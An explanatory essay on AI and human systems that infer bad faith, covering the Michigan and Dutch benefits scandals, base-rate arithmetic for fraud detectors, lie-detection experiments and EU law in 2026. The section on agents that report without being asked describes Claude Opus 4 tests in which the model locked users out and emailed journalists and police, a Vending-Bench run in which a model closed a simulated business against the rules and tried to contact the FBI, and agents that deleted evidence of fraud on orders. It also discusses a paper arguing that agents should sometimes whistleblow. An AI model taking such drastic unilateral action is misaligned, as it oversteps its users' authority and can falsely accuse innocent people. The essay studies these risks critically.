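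When officials suspected a childcare organisation, they sometimes stopped the allowance for every parent who used it. They described this as an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, in effect assuming a base rate of 80%, but the inquiry found no data behind the number. Even if it had been right, one parent in five would have been innocent, with almost no way to prove it because officials handled objections slowly and without enough independence. In one such group, known as CAF 11, the authority continued to treat parents as suspects even after investigators had concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation.

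### Whom the Dutch system hit

Parents with the lowest incomes and the largest debts suffered most, partly because they had the most to repay. Families with a foreign background also faced extra suspicion. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model that learned from past correct and incorrect applications, and officials manually checked the applications it selected. The model used nationality as an indicator, and the Dutch data protection authority found this use improper and discriminatory for the period from 2016 to 2018. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* argues that it led to racial profiling. Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports that the tax authority was also fined because officials used second nationality in deciding whom to investigate.

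The model flagged applications that might be inaccurate, but it didn't determine whether anyone had lied. When officials treat errors as fraud, any bias in whom they check also biases whom they accuse. If two groups make mistakes equally often and officials check one group three times as often, that group will have three times as many people accused of fraud.

Other people were on a tax authority's blacklist of possible fraudsters. The European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* reports that much of the information on the list was incorrect and that the authority was fined €3.7 million for keeping it. An investigator who later consulted the list would have seen an earlier official's suspicion, which is similar to the false "expert" warning that led a model to mark correct work as wrong.

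The number of victims of the Dutch benefits scandal is uncertain. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) relayed a newspaper's finding, based on seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 compensated parents weren't really victims. A researcher who used compensation as ground truth for innocence would therefore mislabel many parents, as would one who used the original accusations as ground truth for guilt.

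### What drove the accusers, and what nobody counted

The Michigan and Dutch agencies both stood to gain from finding fraud. In Michigan, a fund that took in penalties and interest from the accused grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. These institutional conflicts of interest don't prove that anyone accused people to raise money, but they are a reason to discount an agency's statement that a claimant acted in bad faith.

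The two scandals can't show how accurate such systems usually are. They are well documented because the systems failed so badly that courts and parliaments investigated, whereas a system that made few mistakes would have attracted little attention. The reviews also looked only at people who had been accused. Readers can't calculate sensitivity from them because nobody counted the undetected frauds, and they can't calculate a false-positive rate without knowing how many honest claimants there were.

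These cases show how a routine process can produce a finding of intent when the record contains little or no evidence of it. MiDAS recorded deliberate fraud by default when a claimant didn't reply to its questionnaire, and Dutch officials often inferred malice or gross negligence from a late notification. A language model could improve on MiDAS by reading a claimant's letter of explanation, but there would be no letter if the questionnaire had never reached the claimant. The audit agents that filled in workpapers when evidence was missing made a similar mistake, although no rule required it.

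### Agents that report without being asked

MiDAS accused people because its owners built it to do so, but a language-model agent that can send email might accuse someone even if nobody asked it to look for wrongdoing.

Anthropic's 2025 system card (a safety report) for its model Claude Opus 4 describes some tests in which the model acted against its users. When it had access to a computer's command line, found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and had instructions to show initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that the model could take these steps in error if users gave it incomplete or misleading information.

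A false report of this kind requires a wrong inference and then a decision to act on it. If an agent reports only people it believes to be guilty, the two combine as follows:

P(report | innocent) = P(infers guilt | innocent) × P(report | innocent, infers guilt)

An agent that wrongly suspects 2% of honest officers and reports half of those it suspects will report 1% of honest officers. A developer could train the agent never to contact outsiders, and it would then report almost none of the officers it suspects. But it would still suspect honest people just as often, and might tell its user instead.

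In one run of *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 test in which models run a simulated vending machine business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow. When the usual $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, the model mistook this for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. As with Michigan's averaged wages, the software treated a discrepancy between two accounts as evidence of dishonesty instead of checking its own for errors. But a single run shows only that this can happen, and the model was already old by 2026.

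Newer models differ greatly in how readily they report cheating by other agents. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), AI agents worked in teams, some of which included a peer that cheated. The researchers checked whether the other agents mentioned the cheating in their final reports. Claude Opus mentioned it in 90.0% of reports when it wasn't told to expect an auditor and in 96.7% when it was. Claude Sonnet mentioned it in 86.7% of reports in both conditions, and the other models mentioned it in 0% to 20%.

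Across all models, expecting an auditor made only a small difference (31.0% against 29.0%), which wasn't statistically significant. For Opus, the percentages would fit 30 reports in each condition, which would mean an increase of just two reports. The choice of model mattered far more, so two organisations with equally honest staff could receive very different numbers of accusations if they bought their agents from different companies.

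These rates measure how often an agent accused another AI agent of cheating in a report it had to write anyway, so they don't show how likely Claude is to report a person to the police. The accused agent had also really cheated, so the rates resemble sensitivity, and an agent that accused every peer of cheating would have scored 100%.

A low reporting rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may have missed the cheating or noticed it and kept quiet. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) partly separates these possibilities. In its scenario, an employee plans to report fraud to the authorities, and the messages suggest that the chief executive has done the employee serious harm. The chief executive then tells an AI agent to delete the messages. The researchers sorted the agents' responses into four types:

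| Response | What the agent does | What it reveals about the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Tries to get help for the employee | The agent recognised the danger |
| Neutral | Refuses or doesn't respond | Depends on the reason it gives |
| Illegal, implicit | Deletes the messages with little reflection | Unclear |
| Illegal, explicit | Reasons about the fraud or violence and deletes the messages | The agent recognised the crime and helped to hide it |

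The last column is an interpretation of the researchers' categories. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to delete the messages and recommended contacting the authorities. Agents in the last category had drawn the right conclusion, so better theory of mind wouldn't have changed the outcome. But the scenario leaves little doubt about guilt, while real files are usually difficult because an innocent explanation remains possible.

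An agent's role may matter too. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) studies an assistant that finds a concealed message during another task, such as handling an invoice that still needs review. The assistant has not been told to monitor anyone and had no part in producing the message. This is closer to unasked reporting than an earlier experiment the paper cites, in which an agent was ordered to spy and report. The paper also distinguishes reports by who receives them. In another study it cites, Claude Sonnet warned its user after detecting an attempt to hijack its instructions, sometimes leaving its task unfinished as a result. A warning to the user lets a person decide what to do next, so a mistaken one usually does less damage than a mistaken email to a regulator.

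To find out how often agents accuse innocent people, researchers would need two versions of each scenario. In one, the purchasing officer would have hidden the family tie. In the other, an equally suspicious award would have an innocent explanation somewhere in the files, such as a signed declaration of the tie. Researchers could record the agent's estimate of guilt separately from its actions. If the agent reported the officer in both versions without opening the declaration, the problem would be how it searched. If it read the declaration and still reported the officer, the problem would be its judgment or its readiness to act.

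### Whether agents should be able to report

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) that AI agents should sometimes be able to report wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them. Their basic reason is that nobody can write rules that foresee every situation, so an agent that can never break a rule, including a rule of secrecy, will sometimes help to do harm.

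Slavkovik and colleagues also point out that companies know far more about their products than users do. For example, websites ask visitors for permission to collect data, but studies have found some collecting it without consent. An agent inside the consent system could notice this, tell the company, and go to an auditor or regulator if nothing changed. Companies process more data than people can monitor, and the researchers see no reason to rule out AI for whistleblowing if it is reasonable to use it for auditing.

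The objections are strongest when the agent would report its user. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart speaker that overhears people planning a terrorist attack, and a smart home that detects marijuana smoke from a teenager's room and calls the police. They favour very strong privacy protection in the home. Companies also have reasons to refuse such agents. Reporting features cost money and would expose what companies prefer to keep private, and attackers could use them to extract confidential information or file false reports.

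The paper doesn't work through the problem of base rates. Where fraud is rare, most of an agent's reports could be false even if it flags only a small share of honest people. A human whistleblower usually reports one employer after months or years there, whereas an agent can repeat the same mistake in every file it opens.

Slavkovik and colleagues want to prevent what they call "random snitching". They propose a ladder on which an agent reports first to internal compliance staff, then to an independent auditor and finally to a regulator, skipping the first step only in urgent cases. A report would count as protected whistleblowing if it meets all of these conditions:

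- It discloses something confidential through an authorised channel.
- It concerns the organisation that makes or deploys the agent.
- The agent had privileged access to the information.
- The agent alleges non-trivial wrongdoing.
- The allegation is coherent, and highly reliable evidence doesn't contradict it.
- The agent has followed the ladder.

An investigator would then examine the claim, and the agent's identity would stay sealed. The paper treats other confidential disclosures through reporting channels as unauthorised and subject to sanctions.

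The ladder handles the decision to act well, because a mistaken report would normally reach a compliance officer before the police. The condition on evidence is much weaker. An allegation that the purchasing officer took a bribe would pass because it is coherent and nothing in the file contradicts it, even though the officer is probably innocent. The Supreme Court rejected a similarly weak standard in Tellabs and required judges to weigh innocent explanations too. The proposal leaves that comparison to whoever investigates the report.

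It also leaves out most accusations against individuals. Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about a user as a question of when to break confidentiality and say little about reports about anyone else. If the purchasing officer were the agent's user, the ladder wouldn't apply.

They add that the law has not settled who is liable for a machine's wrongful report. An EU directive protects human whistleblowers, but it is unclear whether it also covers someone who sets up an agent to report on their behalf. A wrongly accused person would need to know whom to sue. Bauserman knew, because a state agency had accused him, but he still waited more than seven years for a ruling that he could seek damages.

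## Using motive inference to oversee people

An employer could make many false accusations by running a detector over everyone's email and acting on the results, even without an AI agent that reports people unasked. How many of the accusations would be false depends on both the detector and how few employees are acting in bad faith.

### Ten thousand employees

Suppose that 50 of a company's 10,000 employees are acting in bad faith. The company's detector has a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%, close to the average accuracy of automated lie detection. It flags about 38 of the guilty employees and about 2,490 of the 9,950 innocent ones, so about 1.5% of the people it flags are guilty. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose a quarter of its staff and still employ 12 guilty people.

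The general formula is:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false-positive rate and *b* is the base rate. Half of the flags are right when true and false positives are equally common, so that f = s × b / (1 − b). With these numbers, *f* is 0.75 × 0.005 / 0.995, or about 0.4%. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 25% to about 0.4% without loss of sensitivity.

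Raising the cut-off wouldn't achieve this. If the suspicion scores of guilty and innocent employees follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags only 0.4% of innocent employees also reduces sensitivity to about 10%. The detector would then flag about 5 guilty people and 40 innocent ones, a precision of 11%.

The problem gets worse when a detector judges messages instead of people. Misconduct often makes up less than 0.01% of a company's messages, according to RegTech Analyst's *Reducing false positives in AI risk detection*, an article relaying advice from the software vendor Theta Lake. False alarms also accumulate across an employee's messages. If a detector wrongly flags one honest message in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an honest employee who sends 1,000 messages a year has a 63% chance of at least one false flag that year.

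### Flags that only order a queue

A flag does less harm if it only moves a file up the queue for a human investigator. Suppose the company can investigate 200 people. It will examine one guilty person on average if it picks them at random, and three if it picks them from the flagged group. An innocent employee may lose nothing if the investigator reads the file privately and closes it.

The investigator still has to separate the guilty from a much larger number of innocent people who were also flagged. If a review of all 2,525 flagged employees correctly confirmed 90% of the guilty and wrongly confirmed only 5% of the innocent, the company would accuse 34 guilty people and 124 innocent ones. To be 95% sure of each accusation, it would need a review that wrongly confirms fewer than one innocent person in 1,000. Reading the same emails a second time is unlikely to be that reliable, but checking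 bank records might be.

The detector is much more useful if an employer looks for hard facts first. Suppose a council compares its purchasing records with company and civil registers and finds 40 officers with undeclared family ties, ten of whom acted in bad faith. The same detector would flag seven or eight of the ten guilty officers and seven or eight of the 30 innocent ones. Half of its flags would be right, solely because the base rate of bad faith has risen from 0.5% to 25%.

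Investigators who open only the flagged files in the queue never discover the 12 guilty employees the detector missed, and may conclude that it misses nobody. The company could help reveal such misses by adding randomly chosen files without telling investigators which ones they are, although 200 of these files would contain only about one guilty person. The company should also delete flags that investigators can't substantiate, because a later manager could mistake an old flag for evidence, as could happen with the Dutch tax authority's blacklist.

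### People who see a machine's verdict

Researchers can test whether a human reviewer corrects a detector's errors. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) had volunteers write about a real weekend plan and an invented one, with a £2 bonus for deceiving a later reader. The researchers trained a small language model on the statements. It was right 67% of the time, recognising 81% of the lies but only 53% of the honest statements.

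Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They knew that half of the statements were lies, earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and knew that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers' figures imply the following rates:

| Who judged | Lies called lies | Honest statements called lies |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 16% | 23% |
| People who always saw the detector's verdict | 37% | 24% |
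| People who could buy the verdict for £0.05 | 33% | 31% |
| The detector alone | 81% | 47% |

People who judged alone accused 19% of writers and were no better than chance at identifying the liars. Always showing the verdict raised the accusation rate to 30%, and nearly all of the additional accusations were correct. Selling the verdict raised the rate to 32%, but about a third of the additional accusations were false. The difference between 24% and 31% could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 255 honest statements.

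When people could buy the verdict, only 31% did. Of the buyers who were told that the statement was a lie, 85% accused the writer, compared with 40% of people who saw the same verdict without asking for it. The buyers don't seem to have been unusually suspicious already. In another group, the researchers let people request the verdict but then withheld it. Those who had asked for it accused 28% of writers, not significantly more than the 21% accused by those who hadn't.

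An investigator who chooses to consult a detector is probably more like the buyers in the experiment. Following the detector's accusations was fairly sensible there, because 63% of them were correct. If only one statement in 200 were a lie, fewer than 1% of its accusations would be correct.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite problem in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. They showed each of 373 people ten statements about events such as car accidents and operations, with a reason the writer might have lied. A slider next to each statement showed the verdict and confidence of a fictitious AI. The researchers generated these verdicts to be right either 89% or 54% of the time. Participants then gave their own answer on an identical slider.

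When the supposed AI called a statement deceptive, participants put their slider an average of 19 points closer to "truthful" on a 100-point scale. When it called a statement truthful, they moved only 5 points toward "deceptive". The better AI had a ROC-AUC of 0.90, but participants who saw its verdicts made the results worse with their changes, scoring 0.76. With the weaker AI, participants scored 0.57, not significantly different from the AI's 0.54.

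The study also reports that people departed further from accusations as the AI became more confident. This is weaker evidence that they rejected the accusations than it seems, because averaging their own scores with the AI's would have the same effect. Suppose a participant thinks a statement is probably true, at +20, and averages this with the AI's score. If the AI's score is −10, the participant answers +5, which is 15 points away. If it is −50, the participant answers −15, which is 35 points away, even though the AI has persuaded the participant to make an accusation.

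The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 was a real loss of accuracy, even if averaging explains it. But the imaginary detector was far better than the average real one, so people may have good reason to distrust real detectors. Loconte and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere in which a real program was 69% accurate alone, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it or adjust its scores.

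### Why human review can fail in both directions

These experiments gave reviewers the statement and the machine's verdict but no other evidence about the writer. People are poor at detecting lies from text, so the reviewers mainly had to decide how much to trust the machine. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical leads them to confirm fewer of its false accusations but also to dismiss more of its correct ones.

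Workplace conditions could cause either error. In the company with 10,000 employees, a reviewer would see about 66 innocent people for every guilty one, and might well start closing files unread, since closing every file would be right 98.5% of the time. But a manager might also confirm false flags, because he can blame the software for those, while he would have to explain clearing someone who was later caught stealing. Michigan's staff could base fraud findings on the same if-then rules as MiDAS, so their involvement didn't guarantee an independent judgment.

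von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people may use a detector partly to pass on responsibility for the accusation. Their evidence for this is mixed. People who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation were no more likely to request the verdict, while people who thought the detector was better than humans were.

A reviewer is more likely to correct the machine if they have information it lacked. In the purchasing case, the reviewer could phone the colleague who received the email, or ask the cleaning firm's other customers about its work. The reviewer could also record a judgment before seeing the score, so the company can later check whether the score changed that judgment. These experiments tested neither practice.

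### Explanations and the chance to answer

A model can give a reason for almost any flag, and the reason may be convincing even if it didn't affect the model's decision. For example, a model might flag an officer as suspicious because of the dialect in the officer's emails but cite the contract's price as the reason. An investigator who checked the price would find it accurate and become more confident in the flag, even though the price had no effect on it.

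The investigator would do better to delete the price from the file and run the model again. If the suspicion score falls from 80 to 30, the price affected it. If the score stays at 80, something else may have caused the verdict, or the file may contain enough other evidence to support it without the price. To find out which, the investigator would have to change other details too, including some that shouldn't matter, such as the dialect. This is the paired-file method applied to one person's case, and it is practical because a model can reread a file quickly.

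The accused person also needs a specific claim to answer. Nobody can rebut "our system found indications of bad faith". But an officer who is told that the register lists the firm's owner as their cousin, and that the council has no declaration of the tie, can produce a signed copy of the declaration or point out that the register has the wrong person. The notice should arrive before any penalty, and silence shouldn't count as an admission.

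Feeding the officer's reply back into the same model could be risky. In an earlier experiment, models blamed people more when their accounts contained self-justifying language, and even an honest reply to an accusation is bound to contain some. A human investigator should instead look for checkable facts in the reply.

### Effects on what people write

Employees who know that software scans their messages for signs of bad faith have a reason to write differently. An officer who once wrote "keep this simple" might phone instead, to avoid explaining the phrase later. An officer who is hiding something has even more reason to call. The emails would then contain fewer innocent remarks that look suspicious, but also less evidence of real misconduct.

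The greater loss may be candour. An engineer who writes "I don't think this test was good enough" helps the company, but the message is also evidence that the recipients knew about a problem. If the detector flags such messages, engineers may stop writing them. The size of this effect is uncertain, because these experiments tested how readers react to a detector but not how writers change under long-term monitoring. Von Schenk and colleagues think more accusations could spread distrust, but also that reasonably accurate ones could discourage dishonesty.

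### The case for using it

Nobody can read 10,000 people's email, so without a detector, most misconduct in a large company's records would probably go unread. Investigators depend on tips, keyword searches and luck, which miss guilty people and can lead to innocent ones. A model that tripled the number of guilty people found per investigation would be valuable even with a precision of 1.5%, as long as the company treated its flags only as a reason to look for better evidence.

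A model is also easier to test than a group of managers. A company can give it the same 500 files twice, measure how often its answers differ, and change names or dialects to look for bias. Thirty managers would take weeks to do the same, and would probably behave better than usual because they knew they were being tested. Testing a model is essential because one that misreads a dialect can repeat the error in every file, whereas the managers' errors would partly cancel out.

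The strongest argument for using motive inference in oversight is that it could help auditors question powerful people. An auditor may hesitate to ask about a chief executive's relatives because the chief executive can end the auditor's career. The detector experiment suggests that people are reluctant to accuse even strangers, and that seeing a verdict can lead them to make more correct accusations. A program could put the chief executive's contracts in the same queue as everyone else's, which would make it easier for the auditor to raise them.

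Using motive inference to oversee a chief executive works only if the program can read the executive's records and the results go to someone the executive doesn't control. The people who buy such a program usually decide whose records it reads. Michigan and the Netherlands used theirs on people claiming benefits, who had little power to object. A company that wanted to use one for accountability could start with its directors and largest contracts. There would be fewer files to check, with more money at stake in each and more public records to compare them with.

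### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act covers several of these uses, but one of its main restrictions doesn't apply to text. The rules most relevant to inferring motives are:

| Rule | Covers systems that read text? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | Yes | February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | No, only biometric data | February 2025 |
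| Duties for high-risk systems, including some used in policing, employment and benefits | Yes | December 2027, later or never for some existing systems |
| Data-protection limits on fully automated decisions | Yes | May 2018 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and set the later date for high-risk systems. The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect a few days later.

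**Policing.** The AI Act's amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans systems that assess someone's risk of committing a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The ban applies to any type of data, so it would cover a model that predicted fraud from personality traits inferred from someone's emails. It doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", an exception that resembles the advice to look for hard facts first.

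The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. In one example, a tax authority uses traits such as dual nationality and number of children to search all tax returns for potential criminals. The Commission considers that such a system would normally be illegal. But it excludes from the ban administrative investigations of irregularities in tax, procurement or spending, so a council's internal inquiry into the purchasing officer would probably not be covered. It also excludes most companies that screen people to protect their own financial interests, and systems that assess companies rather than individuals.

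The Act classifies many other systems as high-risk instead of banning them. These include systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, decide whether to grant or reclaim benefits, or help police evaluate the reliability of evidence. They also include police "polygraphs or similar tools", which could cover a program that looks for lies in written statements. None of these entries is limited to biometric data.

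The law firm Addleshaw Goddard concludes from the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 that an employer can't avoid the classification by adding a human reviewer. Another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), adds that a listed system can't use the exemption for lower-risk tools if it profiles people, for example by scoring their reliability or behaviour.

A high-risk system needs overseers who understand its limits, know the danger of trusting it too readily, and have the authority to stop it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A council that installed a detector in 2026 could therefore run it for almost four years without meeting these duties, and a private company that never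 significantly changed its detector might never have to meet them.

The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. It bans using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers analysing the rhythm of someone's typing but not the content of a written text. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud.

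It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban mentions only emotions, although the Dutch data protection authority reads it as covering intentions too, and the Commission's guidelines can be read the same way. On that broader reading, an employer couldn't use an employee's voice on a call to infer an intention to deceive but could use a transcript of the same call. This distinction is hard to justify by accuracy alone, because the Act's reasons for the ban include limited reliability and poor generalisation to new situations, and lie detection from text has both problems.

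**Data protection.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data of any kind, including emails. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, as a dismissal or a fraud finding would. It makes exceptions for decisions that a law authorises, that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so the current text may differ.

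The word "solely" is open to interpretation. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. If reviewers accused 85% of the people a detector flagged, as the buyers in the experiment did, a lawyer could argue that the detector was in effect making the decisions. The Commission's guidelines discuss an earlier case about screening air passengers, in which the court required a person to examine every positive match individually to find false positives.

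Other parts of data-protection law can limit monitoring even when people make the final decision. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that in 2022 Hungary's data-protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and asked the bank to weigh its interests separately against those of its employees, who were in a weak position to object. The same reasoning could apply to a program that looks for signs of bad faith in employees' emails.

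### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Testing a detector on local data is the best-supported practice. Researchers have repeatedly found that detectors do worse on new datasets, and vendors sometimes demonstrate their products on collections where half the cases are fraudulent. Theta Lake advises asking for precision and sensitivity on data with a realistic share of misconduct, and checking whether a "hit" means a sentence or a whole email thread.

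A company can estimate a detector's false-positive rate without knowing who is guilty. If nearly everyone is honest, the share of employees that the detector flags is almost the same as its false-positive rate. A detector that flags 250 of 1,000 typical employees therefore has a false-positive rate of about 25%, which makes it unsuitable for making accusations. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because the company has to find enough guilty employees to test the detector on. At a base rate of 0.5%, it would have to investigate 6,000 people thoroughly to find about 30.

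Testing for bias may require data about ethnicity or religion, which EU law strongly protects. The amended AI Act lets employers and other users of AI systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act doesn't require them to look for bias, so an employer can choose not to test for it.

Studies have only indirectly tested *abstention*, which means letting a model answer that the evidence is insufficient. GPT-4 was sometimes too cautious about the faux pas stories, whereas the models that judged jokes were rarely cautious enough. A model given an "inconclusive" option may therefore use it too often or too rarely. The organisation also has to treat an inconclusive answer as no evidence, unlike Michigan's agency, which turned missing answers into findings of fraud.

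A more ambitious safeguard is to replace the model's verdict with a list of the facts that suggest an improper motive, the documents they come from, the innocent explanations, and the evidence that would show which explanation is right. For the purchasing officer, the list might include the family tie, the price difference, the lowest bidder's record, and whether the council has a declaration on file. An investigator can check each of these items, unlike a suspicion score of 81.

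The closest test is the simulated company, where requiring several kinds of evidence made false alarms rare but slowed detection. That simulation didn't involve human investigators. A list could still mislead them if it contained nine suspicious details and one ordinary explanation that was correct. Researchers could give investigators the same files with either a verdict or a list, include a realistic share of innocent people, and compare the number of false accusations in each group.

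Appeals have long been used, but the evidence on how well they work comes from cases rather than controlled experiments. In Michigan, few fraud findings survived an appeal, but the agency's later review also reversed most of those that nobody had appealed. An appeal can correct an accusation only if the person knows about it, understands it and has the means to contest it. An organisation could instead have an independent reviewer examine a random sample of uncontested accusations, and reopen similar cases when the sample contains many errors.
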